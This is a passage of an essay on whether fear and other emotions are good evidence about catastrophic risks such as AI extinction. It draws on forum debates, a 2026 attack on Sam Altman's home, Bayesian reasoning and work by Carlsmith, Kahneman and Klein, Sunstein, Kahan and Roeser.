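The evidence on anxiety is mostly personal testimony. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called tcelferact wrote that titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were extremely tough emotionally and made them use the forum less, and suspected that others felt the same. Experiments can't test this complaint well, because a participant reads one message, whereas a regular reader of the forum might see several such titles a week for years. The film *The Day After* made some viewers more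 worried, but the increase in people's thoughts about nuclear war faded within weeks. To find out whether warnings do lasting damage to mental health, researchers would have to follow heavy readers for months and compare them with similar people who read less.

### Despair without a proposal

The more serious worry is that frightened people give up. Single messages don't seem to reliably cause this. After watching *The Day After*, people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but said they were more willing to try, and Roniger's fear article slightly increased readers' intentions to look for more information. Again, people who read about extinction every day could react differently, and tcelferact's post was about their situation.

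In the post, tcelferact asked authors to consider, before publishing, "what action am I asking readers to take as a result of this information". Yudkowsky's article for *Time* passed this test, in tcelferact's view, because although harrowing, it called for particular policies. The post was about distress that serves no purpose, which tcelferact suspected some authors of unknowingly spreading to relieve their own. Authors were not asked to be less gloomy or to hold back realistic appraisals.

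One commenter replied, and another agreed, that authors should put truth ahead of how the forum feels wherever the two conflict. This repeats what tcelferact had already conceded, but the conflict is real, because the worse an author thinks the situation is, the fewer useful actions they will have to propose. If everyone followed the rule strictly, the most pessimistic members would publish least, and the forum would look more hopeful than its members are.

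A similar objection came up when someone proposed tags for pessimistic posts, so that overwhelmed readers could hide them. Tcelferact thought there was something wrong with letting people filter out only the bad news about AI, and preferred to rely on authors' restraint. But distress also affects who takes part. If gloomy titles drive away the readers who take them most to heart, the discussion loses those people's knowledge, and they can't correct posts they never see. The request seems reasonable as something for authors to consider, but not as a condition for posting.

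The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that despair and resignation were probably the least useful emotions, because they lead people to wait passively for disaster. He thought anger and moral outrage were possibly more useful, because they move people to rally others. He admitted that outrage makes people more tribal, gets in the way of objective analysis and can motivate violence, but he thought effective altruists leaned too far towards neutrality. Tcelferact didn't object to outrage, provided the author also said what they were doing and what readers should do.

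The petition study partly supports that proviso, since outrage was associated with reposts and the language of action with signatures. Outrage also has a drawback that Miller didn't mention. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that social media users overestimate how outraged other people are, and that this makes them think political groups are more hostile and extreme than they are. An AI researcher who reads many furious posts may conclude that campaigners hate her, even when most of them are only worried.

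### Violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. In July Abrams argued that apocalyptic talk about AI may be making such attacks more likely. She wrote that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support or commit extreme acts to prevent it. She noted that the suspect had said on a podcast that AI would likely end the human race, and that his manifesto listed AI leaders to kill.

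Abrams drew parallels with other violent people and groups. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly twenty years of bombings by predicting that modern technology would lead to disaster. The leader of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The Islamic State used a vision of the last days to suspend ordinary moral rules, and some white supremacists try to hasten the collapse of society. Abrams concluded that AI leaders should be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and that the story told about AI should rest on facts rather than fear.

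These cases make the link plausible. The suspect's reported words are direct evidence that a belief about extinction was part of his motive. Such a belief can make violence seem justified in a way that few others could, because using force to stop someone who is about to kill everybody can look like self-defence. But Abrams chose her examples because they were violent, so they can't show how often people with such beliefs become violent. Her own figures suggest that it is extremely rare. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

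Apocalyptic belief could still multiply a tiny risk. If it raised a person's chance of committing an attack from one in a hundred million to one in ten million, nearly every believer would remain peaceful, but Altman would have good reason to increase his security. We can't infer from one attack whether this is happening. If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, a single attack in some period is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6. To estimate the effect of belief, a researcher would also need to know how many people hold it and how often similar people without it turn violent. Estimating the effect of rhetoric would require knowing whether a calmer statement of the same danger would also have moved the attacker to act.

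The contrast between facts and fear is also hard to maintain, because if AI really might kill everyone, an accurate warning will alarm people however calm its wording. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic narratives include Anthropic's call to slow down AI to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems", and Altman's remark that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Neither statement is lurid, and if sentences like these are too frightening, it's hard to see how a company could be as transparent as Abrams wants.

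Her advice is more useful as a warning against exaggeration and against particular ways of directing anger. Miller admits that the emotion he prefers can lead to violence, and the Chinese study suggests that moral-emotional language spreads best when there is an individual to blame. The version of the virus report that blames a negligent executive would therefore be the most likely to spread widely, but it would also give an unstable reader the name of someone to attack. A writer can leave out the name, keep the 1% figure, and say that the remedy is a law on DNA screening, without understating the danger.

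## Whether an emotional reaction is evidence that a catastrophe is likely

A feeling of danger is evidence to the extent that it is more probable if the danger is real than if it is not. Feelings are sometimes good evidence. For example, a mother who senses that something is wrong with her baby is right often enough that doctors listen to her. The same test applies to a reader who feels dread after reading an article about extinction, and who may conclude that the danger must be real because it feels real.

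### The test

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, uses it like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives the claim before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

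Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and an author can frighten 80% of readers whether the danger is real or imaginary. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so being frightened should leave her odds at 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. The same would be true if the author could frighten 99% of readers in both cases.

Now suppose that nobody was trying to frighten her. She visits a laboratory that studies viruses and comes away uneasy. If a visitor like her would feel that way with probability 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

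The ratio for the article may not be exactly 1, since real dangers could be somewhat easier to write about frighteningly. If the author would frighten the reader with probability 0.8 when the danger is real and 0.7 when it is imaginary, the reader should raise their estimate of the danger's probability from 10% to about 11%. But people mostly come across articles that have already moved many others, because the rest don't get shared. An author whose article spreads this way can probably frighten people about almost anything, as good horror writers do.

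### Counting the same facts twice

Even a reaction that depends on the facts adds no further evidence once the reader has taken those facts into account. Suppose she learns that the laboratory had three leaks last year, and thinks this is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 (10%) to 3:9 (25%). If she then doubles them because the news scares her, she counts the leaks twice and reaches 6:9 (40%).

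The second step is wrong because the leaks caused the fear. Anyone who hears about three leaks is about equally likely to be scared whether or not the leaks will lead to a catastrophe. Once she knows about the leaks, the likelihood ratio for her fear is therefore about 1, and her estimate should stay at about 25%.

Her fear could still be informative if it came from something she had noticed but not yet considered. Perhaps the director hesitated when she asked about the leaks. In that case, she can treat her fear as evidence until she works out what bothered her, and after that she should count the hesitation instead of the fear.

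People can make the same mistake with other people's fear. If five friends are all terrified by the same book, and none of them knows anything that isn't in it, their fear doesn't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

### Whether an emotional appeal counts against an argument

*Handling Emotional Appeals*, a post on LessWrong, describes the opposite habit. Its author tunes out emotional religious talk, political speeches and enthusiastic crowds, and suspects that many of the forum's users do the same. The post first claims that the strength of an emotional appeal is uncorrelated with the truth of what it asks people to believe, which in Bayesian terms is a likelihood ratio of 1. It then makes the stronger claim that in our environment an emotional appeal is "a strong indicator against rational argument", which would need a ratio below 1.

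The stronger claim is true only if, among the messages people come across, emotional appeals are more common in those with weak evidence than in those with strong evidence. Suppose a reader thinks an article is equally likely to have strong or weak evidence. If 60% of articles with weak evidence open with an emotional appeal but only 30% of those with strong evidence do, such an opening should lower her confidence that the evidence is strong from 50% to 33%. If the two rates are equal, her confidence should stay at 50%.

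The post cites politics and several large industries whose business is producing emotional appeals. That makes the first pattern plausible for advertising, where a company with nothing special to say about its soap can still show a happy family. The pattern is less clear for arguments about extinction, because a person with good evidence that everyone will die is likely to be upset and may write emotionally.

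Selection can also leave readers with emotional articles that have weaker evidence on average, even when authors with weak evidence use emotion no more often than others. Imagine 1,000 articles, split evenly between strong and weak evidence and, independently, between emotional and dry. If people share an article only if it is emotional or well supported, the 250 dry articles with weak evidence don't circulate. All the remaining dry articles have strong evidence, but only half of the emotional ones do. A reader would then be right to trust an emotional article less than a dry one, although adding a sad story to a well-supported article wouldn't weaken its evidence.

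In either case, emotion is only a clue to how good the evidence is, and it stops being useful once readers have examined the evidence themselves. A bad argument that a danger exists also gives us little reason to think there is no danger, unless we would have expected a better argument by now.

### The charge that AI companies use fear as marketing

Many critics think AI companies' warnings are a kind of advertising. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, by the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026), argues that firms seeking enormous investments need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing seems more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations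 that would sideline its competitors. It also reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus said the companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to soothe the public ahead of their stock market listings.

Suppose the critics are right, and a company would issue such warnings with probability 0.8 whether or not its products were dangerous. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so someone who put the risk at 10% before hearing the warning should still put it at 10% afterwards. The criticism, if correct, removes one reason to believe in the danger but gives no reason to disbelieve in it. Serazio accepts this, writing that the risks can be real even if the warnings are also advertising.

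To conclude that AI is *safer* than they had thought, critics would have to show that companies warn more often when their products are harmless. This could be true, since a company might hide a real danger from regulators or exaggerate the power of a disappointing product. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* gives an example consistent with such exaggeration. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model because it was supposedly too dangerous, and when the company eventually released it, nothing much happened. But one false alarm doesn't show how often companies warn when the danger is real.

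Warnings may also be bad for business. Fast Company cites an NBC poll in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and partly blames AI companies' own messages. If warnings drive customers away, a company that didn't believe them would rarely issue them, and the likelihood ratio would be above 1. However, the same warning could put off customers but also impress investors.

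Some of the evidence people cite in this dispute is consistent with both sides. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the move "fear-based marketing". Soon afterwards, OpenAI restricted access to a security tool of its own. It would have had reason to do so if it found the tool dangerous, but also if it wanted to copy a successful marketing tactic.

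In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the charge is clearly false. He points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he didn't work in the industry. Because Amodei had nothing to sell, this is good evidence that he means what he says, but it is weaker evidence that he is right. People who expected AI to become extremely powerful were more likely to start AI companies, so we should expect to find sincere believers running them whether or not their beliefs are true. A sincere believer can also have commercial reasons for choosing when to repeat a warning.

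Alexander's better evidence comes from people outside the AI companies. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Someone who has already taken those opinions into account should barely raise her estimate of the risk when a chief executive repeats the same arguments, so his motives matter less.

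Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably losing millions in shares. It's hard to see either resignation as marketing, but selection affects their value as evidence too.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each of whom would resign in alarm with probability 2% if the danger were real and 0.5% if it weren't. If we had picked one employee in advance and she then resigned, the likelihood ratio would be 4, enough to raise our estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 31%. But we hear about employees because they resign. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one resignation is over 99% in both cases, so the news that somebody has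 resigned is almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations is stronger evidence, since we would expect about 20 if the danger were real and 5 if it weren't. Alexander says there are dozens of such people across the industry, but to judge how strong that evidence is, we would need to know how many people would have left in alarm even if the danger weren't real.

A company can also act on its warnings in ways that hurt its business. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, since delay can put a company behind its competitors. It isn't conclusive, because the report also describes both companies as wanting to look like cautious market leaders before they list their shares.

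### Checking an argument while it moves you

The LessWrong post suggests that readers who notice an emotional appeal should first examine the evidence calmly, then let the appeal move them if the argument holds up. It doesn't recommend ignoring appeals permanently, because people who do that also miss worthwhile calls to action. Its author isn't sure that people can follow this advice, and an experiment on fallacies gives some reason to share that doubt.

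*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites, 40 of each of five types, such as attacking a person instead of their argument or generalising from too few cases. Language models then wrote four emotional versions of each argument by adding a vivid image or personal anecdote, or by using loaded words. Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments and recorded which fallacy it contained, if any, which emotion they felt most strongly, and how convincing they found it.

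| | Original arguments | Emotional versions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to contain a fallacy | about 91% | about 86% |
| Score for naming the right fallacy (0–1) | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The score combines how many fallacies of each type people found with how often their labels were correct. It fell by 14.5% in relative terms. Yet people found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and they gave most of the arguments the lowest possible rating.

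The emotional versions made flaws harder to identify, but they didn't make bad arguments persuasive. The fall from 91% to 86% is only just larger than its margin of error, which I estimate at nearly five points based on the numbers of arguments.

 

Because every argument in the experiment was fallacious, the result could mean that people became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or just more reluctant to object to anything. Rewriting the arguments may also have changed some of their flaws. In an earlier check on a wider range of models and techniques, the original fallacy survived in 89% of cases, although Chen and colleagues then kept only the techniques and models that did well.

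People who reported feeling fear did worst at naming the fallacy, scoring 0.28, compared with 0.44 for those who felt nothing and 0.53 for those who felt enjoyment. But participants were not randomly assigned to feel fear, so some may have been afraid because they had missed the flaw and believed the argument.

To follow the post's advice, a reader could therefore begin with a version of the argument that has no story. With the family version of the virus report, that means reading the paragraph about the specialists before the one about Tom.

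### When a gut feeling is a skill

The figures of 0.6 and 0.3 for the uneasy visitor were invented, but in some jobs people could find the real figures by counting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied how firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They set out to find where they disagreed about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Interviewers eventually identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

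Suppose a hospital recorded these hunches for 1,000 babies, of whom 100 turned out to have an infection. If the nurses had worried about 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. A nurse's worry would raise the probability of infection from 10% to 57%, even if she couldn't give a reason for it.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, or signs regularly connected with what happens next, and people must be able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse, for example, sees many babies and soon finds out which ones were ill. By contrast, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such forecasting is impossible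 because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

People develop reliable intuitions through feedback, and they get almost none about extinction. Humanity has never died out, so nobody has been able to learn which feelings precede extinction, and if it did die out, nobody would be left to learn from it. A long record of false alarms is also less reassuring than it looks, because people can check the record only if humanity has survived so far.

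Some people may have skilled intuitions about part of the problem. A biosafety inspector who has visited hundreds of laboratories, and later found out whether her suspicions were right, might sense that a laboratory is careless. Her unease would be good evidence about that laboratory, but not about the probability of human extinction this century. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who are skilled at one task often feel equally sure of themselves at a related task where they have no skill. People also can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how confident it feels, because the affect heuristic can produce impressions as compelling as those that come from skill.

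### Being surprised by what you expected

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks his gut feelings about AI were too calm. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he writes that the arguments for danger had convinced him intellectually for years but never felt real. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but when he tried the latest ones, some part of him was still surprised, and he became more worried.

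One of Carlsmith's examples concerns whether we live in a computer simulation. A friend remarked that all sorts of intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations on Earth, and Carlsmith agreed. Months later, he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that he was in a simulation too, although he had already been nearly certain that he would see something like this one day. He learned almost nothing new from the paper, so his earlier gut feeling must not have reflected what he already knew.

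The principle behind this is that a person's current credence, or degree of belief, should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each is:

current credence = sum of (probability of each piece of news × credence after that news)

In Carlsmith's example, someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence before finding out should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. If the model does turn out to be scary smart, they can reasonably raise it to 50%.

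But someone who couldn't yet imagine such a model might guess that their credence would be only 20% after they encountered it. Their current credence should then be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 18%. If they encountered the model, became frightened and jumped to 50%, they would have moved 32 points on news that they had thought 80% likely.

The principle allows people to predict which way their beliefs will move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. The people on board think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will tell them so. They should expect not to see the sign, and so expect their estimate to rise, but only to 10%.

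There is also a limit on how much more worried anyone should expect to become. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence will ever grow to x times its current size. Someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure they will never reach 10%. If they saw a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% to the average, so their current credence would already have to be at least 2%. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of disaster and expect never to become more hopeful.

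### Which self to trust

When someone can foresee a jump like this, at least one of the two credences is wrong, but the principle doesn't determine which. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because their judgement will be worse on the plane. A reader who knows that Tom's story would push her from 1% to 5% is in the same position and should stay at 1%.

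On AI, though, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and to trust feelings formed up close. He compares a journalist who has the accurate casualty count with a soldier on the ground who knows what a casualty means. The comparison seems to support his conclusion only in part, because the soldier understands better how bad each death is but has a less accurate count. Seeing a danger up close could likewise improve someone's sense of how bad it is while making their estimate of its probability worse.

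Carlsmith's revision of his own estimate raises the same problem. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built (0.05 / 0.65). When he imagined facing machines that surpass humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared", and he soon raised his 5% estimate to more than 10%.

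The strength of his fear is a poor guide to whether 8% was too low. It's hard to know what being 8% scared would feel like, and an 8% chance that everyone will die is a good reason to be very scared. Fear is also poorly matched to probability, as it was in the people waiting for an electric shock. The calculation was still useful because it made him notice that he was claiming to be about 92% confident that things would go well even after such machines existed. He could then look for reasons to believe or doubt that.

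A commenter on the essay objected that nobody has well-defined expectations about all their future beliefs, and that gut feelings don't follow Bayes' theorem. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He warns against treating the numbers too rigidly, and says that people who discover their old estimate was far too low should say "oops" and change it, rather than defend it to stay consistent. The principle is more useful for catching mistakes than for calculating exact beliefs.

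### Feeling no fear

If fear is evidence of danger, its absence must be at least some evidence of safety. With the figures for the laboratory visit, the absence of unease has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, so a visitor who felt none should lower her estimate from 10% to 6%.

But calm can be much weaker evidence than fear. Suppose people rarely have a gut reaction to an abstract danger, and would feel afraid 2% of the time if it were real and 1% of the time if it weren't. Fear would still have a likelihood ratio of 2. Calm would have a ratio of 0.98 / 0.99, which would lower an estimate of 10% only to 9.9%.

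Most people feel little about dangers they can't picture, whether those dangers are real or not, and extinction is probably one of them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about death. Many people who know that they will die don't feel it until a doctor shows them the scans, but their earlier calm was not evidence that they wouldn't die. He also describes soldiers leaving for war among flags and smiling relatives, who might have said that they expected to see friends die but did not feel it.

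People may stay calm even when the danger is in front of them. Carlsmith suggests that someone who once dreaded a certain kind of AI might see it arrive and decide that it can't be the frightening thing they had imagined, because they are sitting in the same flat and still have back pain. Their calm would come from getting used to the AI rather than from learning that it is safe.

However, he doesn't think people should explain away every loss of fear. He says that if he meets a future AI and finds it less alarming than he expected, he should count that as evidence that he had been too worried. He recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort. Under that rule, experiments could make a person more worried but never less, even though a good result has to lower their estimate of the risk if a bad one would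 rightly raise it.

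## Whether emotions should count in judging how bad or acceptable a risk is

A government that accepts the panel's 1% estimate still has to judge how bad extinction would be, how much people should give up to prevent it, and whether companies may expose everyone else to such a risk. Frightened or indignant citizens will have views on these questions. Scholars of risk disagree about whether officials should treat those feelings as errors or as necessary for judging well.

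### Fear as an error

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) treats fear mainly as a source of error. He starts with probability neglect, which makes people demand action against a dreadful outcome however unlikely it is. He also attacks the precautionary principle, under which regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has shown that it is likely. He argues that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking risks would forbid both a new technology and a ban on it. People think the principle gives clear advice because they notice only one of these risks. For example, compulsory screening of DNA orders might delay work on vaccines, but a reader who is thinking about Tom is unlikely to think of the patients who would wait longer.

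America's *Laws of Fear*, a critical review of Sunstein's book, lists his three remedies: an anti-catastrophe principle, which limits precaution to harms that could be catastrophic; cost-benefit analysis by expert agencies shielded from political pressure; and "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards better choices without forcing them. Sunstein also suggests that when people fear something very unlikely, the government may do best to change the subject, because even reassurance keeps the danger in their minds.

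He does give fear some weight. In an earlier article, *Probability Neglect*, he says that governments should usually inform frightened people instead of giving in to them. But if information doesn't help, the government should act, provided the benefits exceed the costs. Part of his reason is that fear is itself a harm. Someone who lies awake worrying is worse off even if they are safe. He therefore treats fear as something to relieve, but not as evidence of how bad the feared event would be.

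Suppose a minister reads Tom's story and wants to ban synthetic DNA altogether. Officials who followed Sunstein would ask what the ban would prevent and what its downsides would be, and they would respond very differently to a 0.01% risk and an 8% risk. That would be better than treating the two risks alike. But specialists disagree widely about the probability, so deferring to them doesn't settle it. The officials would also need to know how bad extinction would be, including whether the loss of all later generations counts, and virologists have no special knowledge of that.

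Sunstein is also mostly worried about overreaction. But the people Coleman and colleagues surveyed typically said the risk of extinction would have to be well above their own estimate before preventing it should be society's top priority. A government that tried to calm them would be guarding against overreaction in people who, if anything, underreact.

### Fear as a judgement about values

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Yale law professor Dan Kahan accepts that emotions drive people's views of risk but denies that this makes the views irrational. He thinks that people judging a contested danger often consider what it would mean for their way of life if society treated it as dangerous. Egalitarians tend to worry about commercial technologies, which they associate with inequality. Individualists, who value free markets, tend to dismiss those worries and to fear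 gun control. In Kahan's view, emotion is how people perceive which position fits their values.

The same event can therefore make people afraid of opposite things. Kahan says that after a school shooting, egalitarians picture the dead children and come to see guns as more dangerous, while individualists picture teachers the law had barred from carrying guns and come to see gun *control* as more dangerous. In a survey he cites, 87% of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime, so more crime statistics wouldn't answer their objection.

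Kahan concludes that an agency that dismisses such fears as mistakes is settling a dispute about values while claiming to correct factual errors. Experts know more than the public about casualty rates, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express. In an earlier exchange with Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic argued in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular views of risk as the product of limited reasoning.

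Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested the two theories with an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings mattered more among people who already knew something about it, and among people whom the researchers had given information first. If feelings were a substitute for information, they should have mattered less in both groups.

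Kahan says this was the only study to test the theories directly against each other, and that it is not conclusive. The study does count against the idea that people rely on feelings only when they know nothing. But people who had learned about nanotechnology and judged it dangerous might have come to dislike it as a result, which would also strengthen the link between feelings and judgements of risk. Others may have interpreted the information to suit what they already felt, which would be a bias.

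Two readers of the virus report might disagree about the risk. One distrusts biotechnology companies and thinks the true figure is nearer 8%, while the other resents government inspectors and thinks it is nearer 0.01%. Kahan can explain why they disagree, but their opinions of companies and inspectors don't make the outbreak more or less likely, even if those opinions are right. A regulator could replace both estimates with the panel's 1% without overruling anyone's values. The regulator would overrule people's values by going straight from the 1% to a screening law without asking how much inspection they are willing to accept, or what they think the companies owe them.

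Kahan's objection is a good argument against letting experts make the whole decision, but a weak one against letting them estimate the probability. He more or less accepts this, since he says people of every outlook share an interest in protection from disease and environmental catastrophe. He proposes presenting the science in ways that don't threaten anyone's identity. For example, he reports that individualists took evidence on climate change more seriously when the proposed remedies included nuclear power.

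Kahan also accepts that some emotions express values that the law should reject. Patients who calmly accept much larger surgical risks may still dread catching HIV from an infected surgeon, and he suggests that this fear can express condemnation of the groups people associate with AIDS. Somebody has to decide whether that value is a good one, and the strength of the patient's fear doesn't help with that. Huang's response to Kahan, *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, adds the practical difficulty that emotions about the same risk vary between people and over time, so a regulator who wanted to respect public feeling would still have to choose whose feelings to respect.

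### Roeser's case for moral emotions

In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, goes further than Kahan. She thinks moral emotions can help people discover what is actually right, as well as what fits their culture.

She first claims that the number of deaths doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable. When psychologists asked laypeople to estimate how many people various technologies kill each year, their answers came close to the experts'. But when the psychologists asked how risky the technologies were, the two groups disagreed. Slovic and colleagues found 18 other considerations that affected the laypeople's answers, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the people at risk also benefit, whether there are alternatives, and whether many people could die at once. Moral philosophers raise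 many of the same points against utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the most benefit overall. For example, exposing a factory's neighbours to danger without asking them is harder to justify than letting people climb a dangerous mountain, even if the same number die.

Roeser holds that an emotion is both a feeling and a judgement. Guilt, for example, includes a pang and the belief that one has done wrong. Her main evidence comes from patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost much of their capacity for emotion through brain damage. They did as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew that people shouldn't lie or steal. But they behaved badly towards others, could not work out what to do in particular situations, and gambled recklessly in experiments. Roeser infers that people need moral emotions to grasp whether a particular risk is fair, or whether it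 respects the people exposed to it.

This evidence supports a fairly modest conclusion, because the patients had trouble with concrete situations in their own lives but kept their general moral knowledge. An official drafting a law on DNA screening may rely mostly on that general knowledge.

Roeser thinks emotions can be mistaken, so she wants them to start a debate rather than end it. In her view, people should say what they feel and discuss the concerns behind it. Facts can then correct a fear that rests on a false belief, and compassion can correct a selfish one. She contrasts this with the handling of a Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide underground. In Barendrecht, experts told worried residents that there was no risk and dismissed their concerns as emotional. Resistance grew until the government moved the plan to the province of Groningen. People there objected too, and politicians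 dropped the plan before anyone had properly debated whether the objections were good.

A reader of the virus report might be indignant that suppliers save money by not screening their orders while eight billion people bear the risk. She would be responding to facts that a count of expected deaths omits. Extinction would kill everyone, but only a few companies get the savings, and nobody asked Tom's family whether they accepted the risk.

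Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that the same emotion causes error. Other people usually impose environmental risks on us, they write, so "indignation stirs excess reaction". Both accounts are partly right. People can reasonably object more strongly to a risk that a company imposes than to an equally large natural one. But the company's behaviour is no reason to think the risk more probable than the panel's 1%, and a reader who raises that estimate out of anger has overreacted.

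Roeser's theory supports fear less than it supports indignation or compassion. She says that fear and disgust are ambiguous because they can reflect phobias or factual errors as well as real moral concerns. This matters for existential risk because fear is the emotion that writers on extinction most often try to arouse.

### What could correct an emotion

Roeser's 2020 reply to critics, *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, answers three philosophers who commented on her book of the same name. Madeleine Hayenhjelm finds it plausible that emotions help people judge a situation in front of them, but points out that decisions about risk seldom concern such situations. We know an abstract danger only through a description, and the description determines what will seem important. Tom's story, for example, makes readers feel for a boy in a kitchen and not for the patients a ban on synthetic DNA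 would harm. Roeser replies that emotions can and should play a part in thinking about complex and distant cases too. She grants that they may mislead us there, but so may any other way of thinking about hard cases.

Hayenhjelm also asks how anyone could tell a correct emotion from an incorrect one without a general standard of right and wrong. Roeser answers that the standard is the moral truth, which doesn't depend on what anyone feels, and that people get closer to it by comparing views with others. Her answer explains what would make an emotion correct, but it gives people in a debate no test to apply. Roeser thinks rival theories do no better, and warns that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement because it may hide a shared mistake.

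Hayenhjelm and Roeser also disagree about the public's role. Hayenhjelm argues that a single expert with the right feelings could supply all the moral insight needed, and that democracy is a better reason to include laypeople. Roeser accepts the democratic reason and concedes that one person could grasp everything in theory, but she thinks that in practice everyone misses something.

Sven Nyholm objects to Roeser's moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. He thinks it is controversial and that she doesn't need it. Roeser agrees that people can accept the rest of her theory without it, but thinks it is the best protection against relativism. A racist might reason consistently from the premise that some people are worth less than others. Argument might never change his mind, she says, but compassion might. This example shows that an emotion can lead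 someone to a better view, but not that emotions reveal which view is better, since racists also have strong feelings.

Steffen Steinert, the third critic, asks how people could improve their emotional judgement. Roeser suggests teaching it across the school curriculum and using art in settings that encourage people to reflect on their reactions.

Blancke (2014), in *Are Emotions Reliable Guides for Policy Making?*, argues that if emotions are sometimes wrong, something other than the emotion has to determine when to trust it. Roeser relies on sympathy and compassion to correct other emotions, but people sympathise more with the good-looking, and may feel for one victim while ignoring thousands. If we need another emotion to correct our sympathy, we also need a way to tell when to trust that emotion. Blancke similarly argues against Kahan that people's values can be mistaken, so an emotion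 that expresses them accurately could still be a bad guide.

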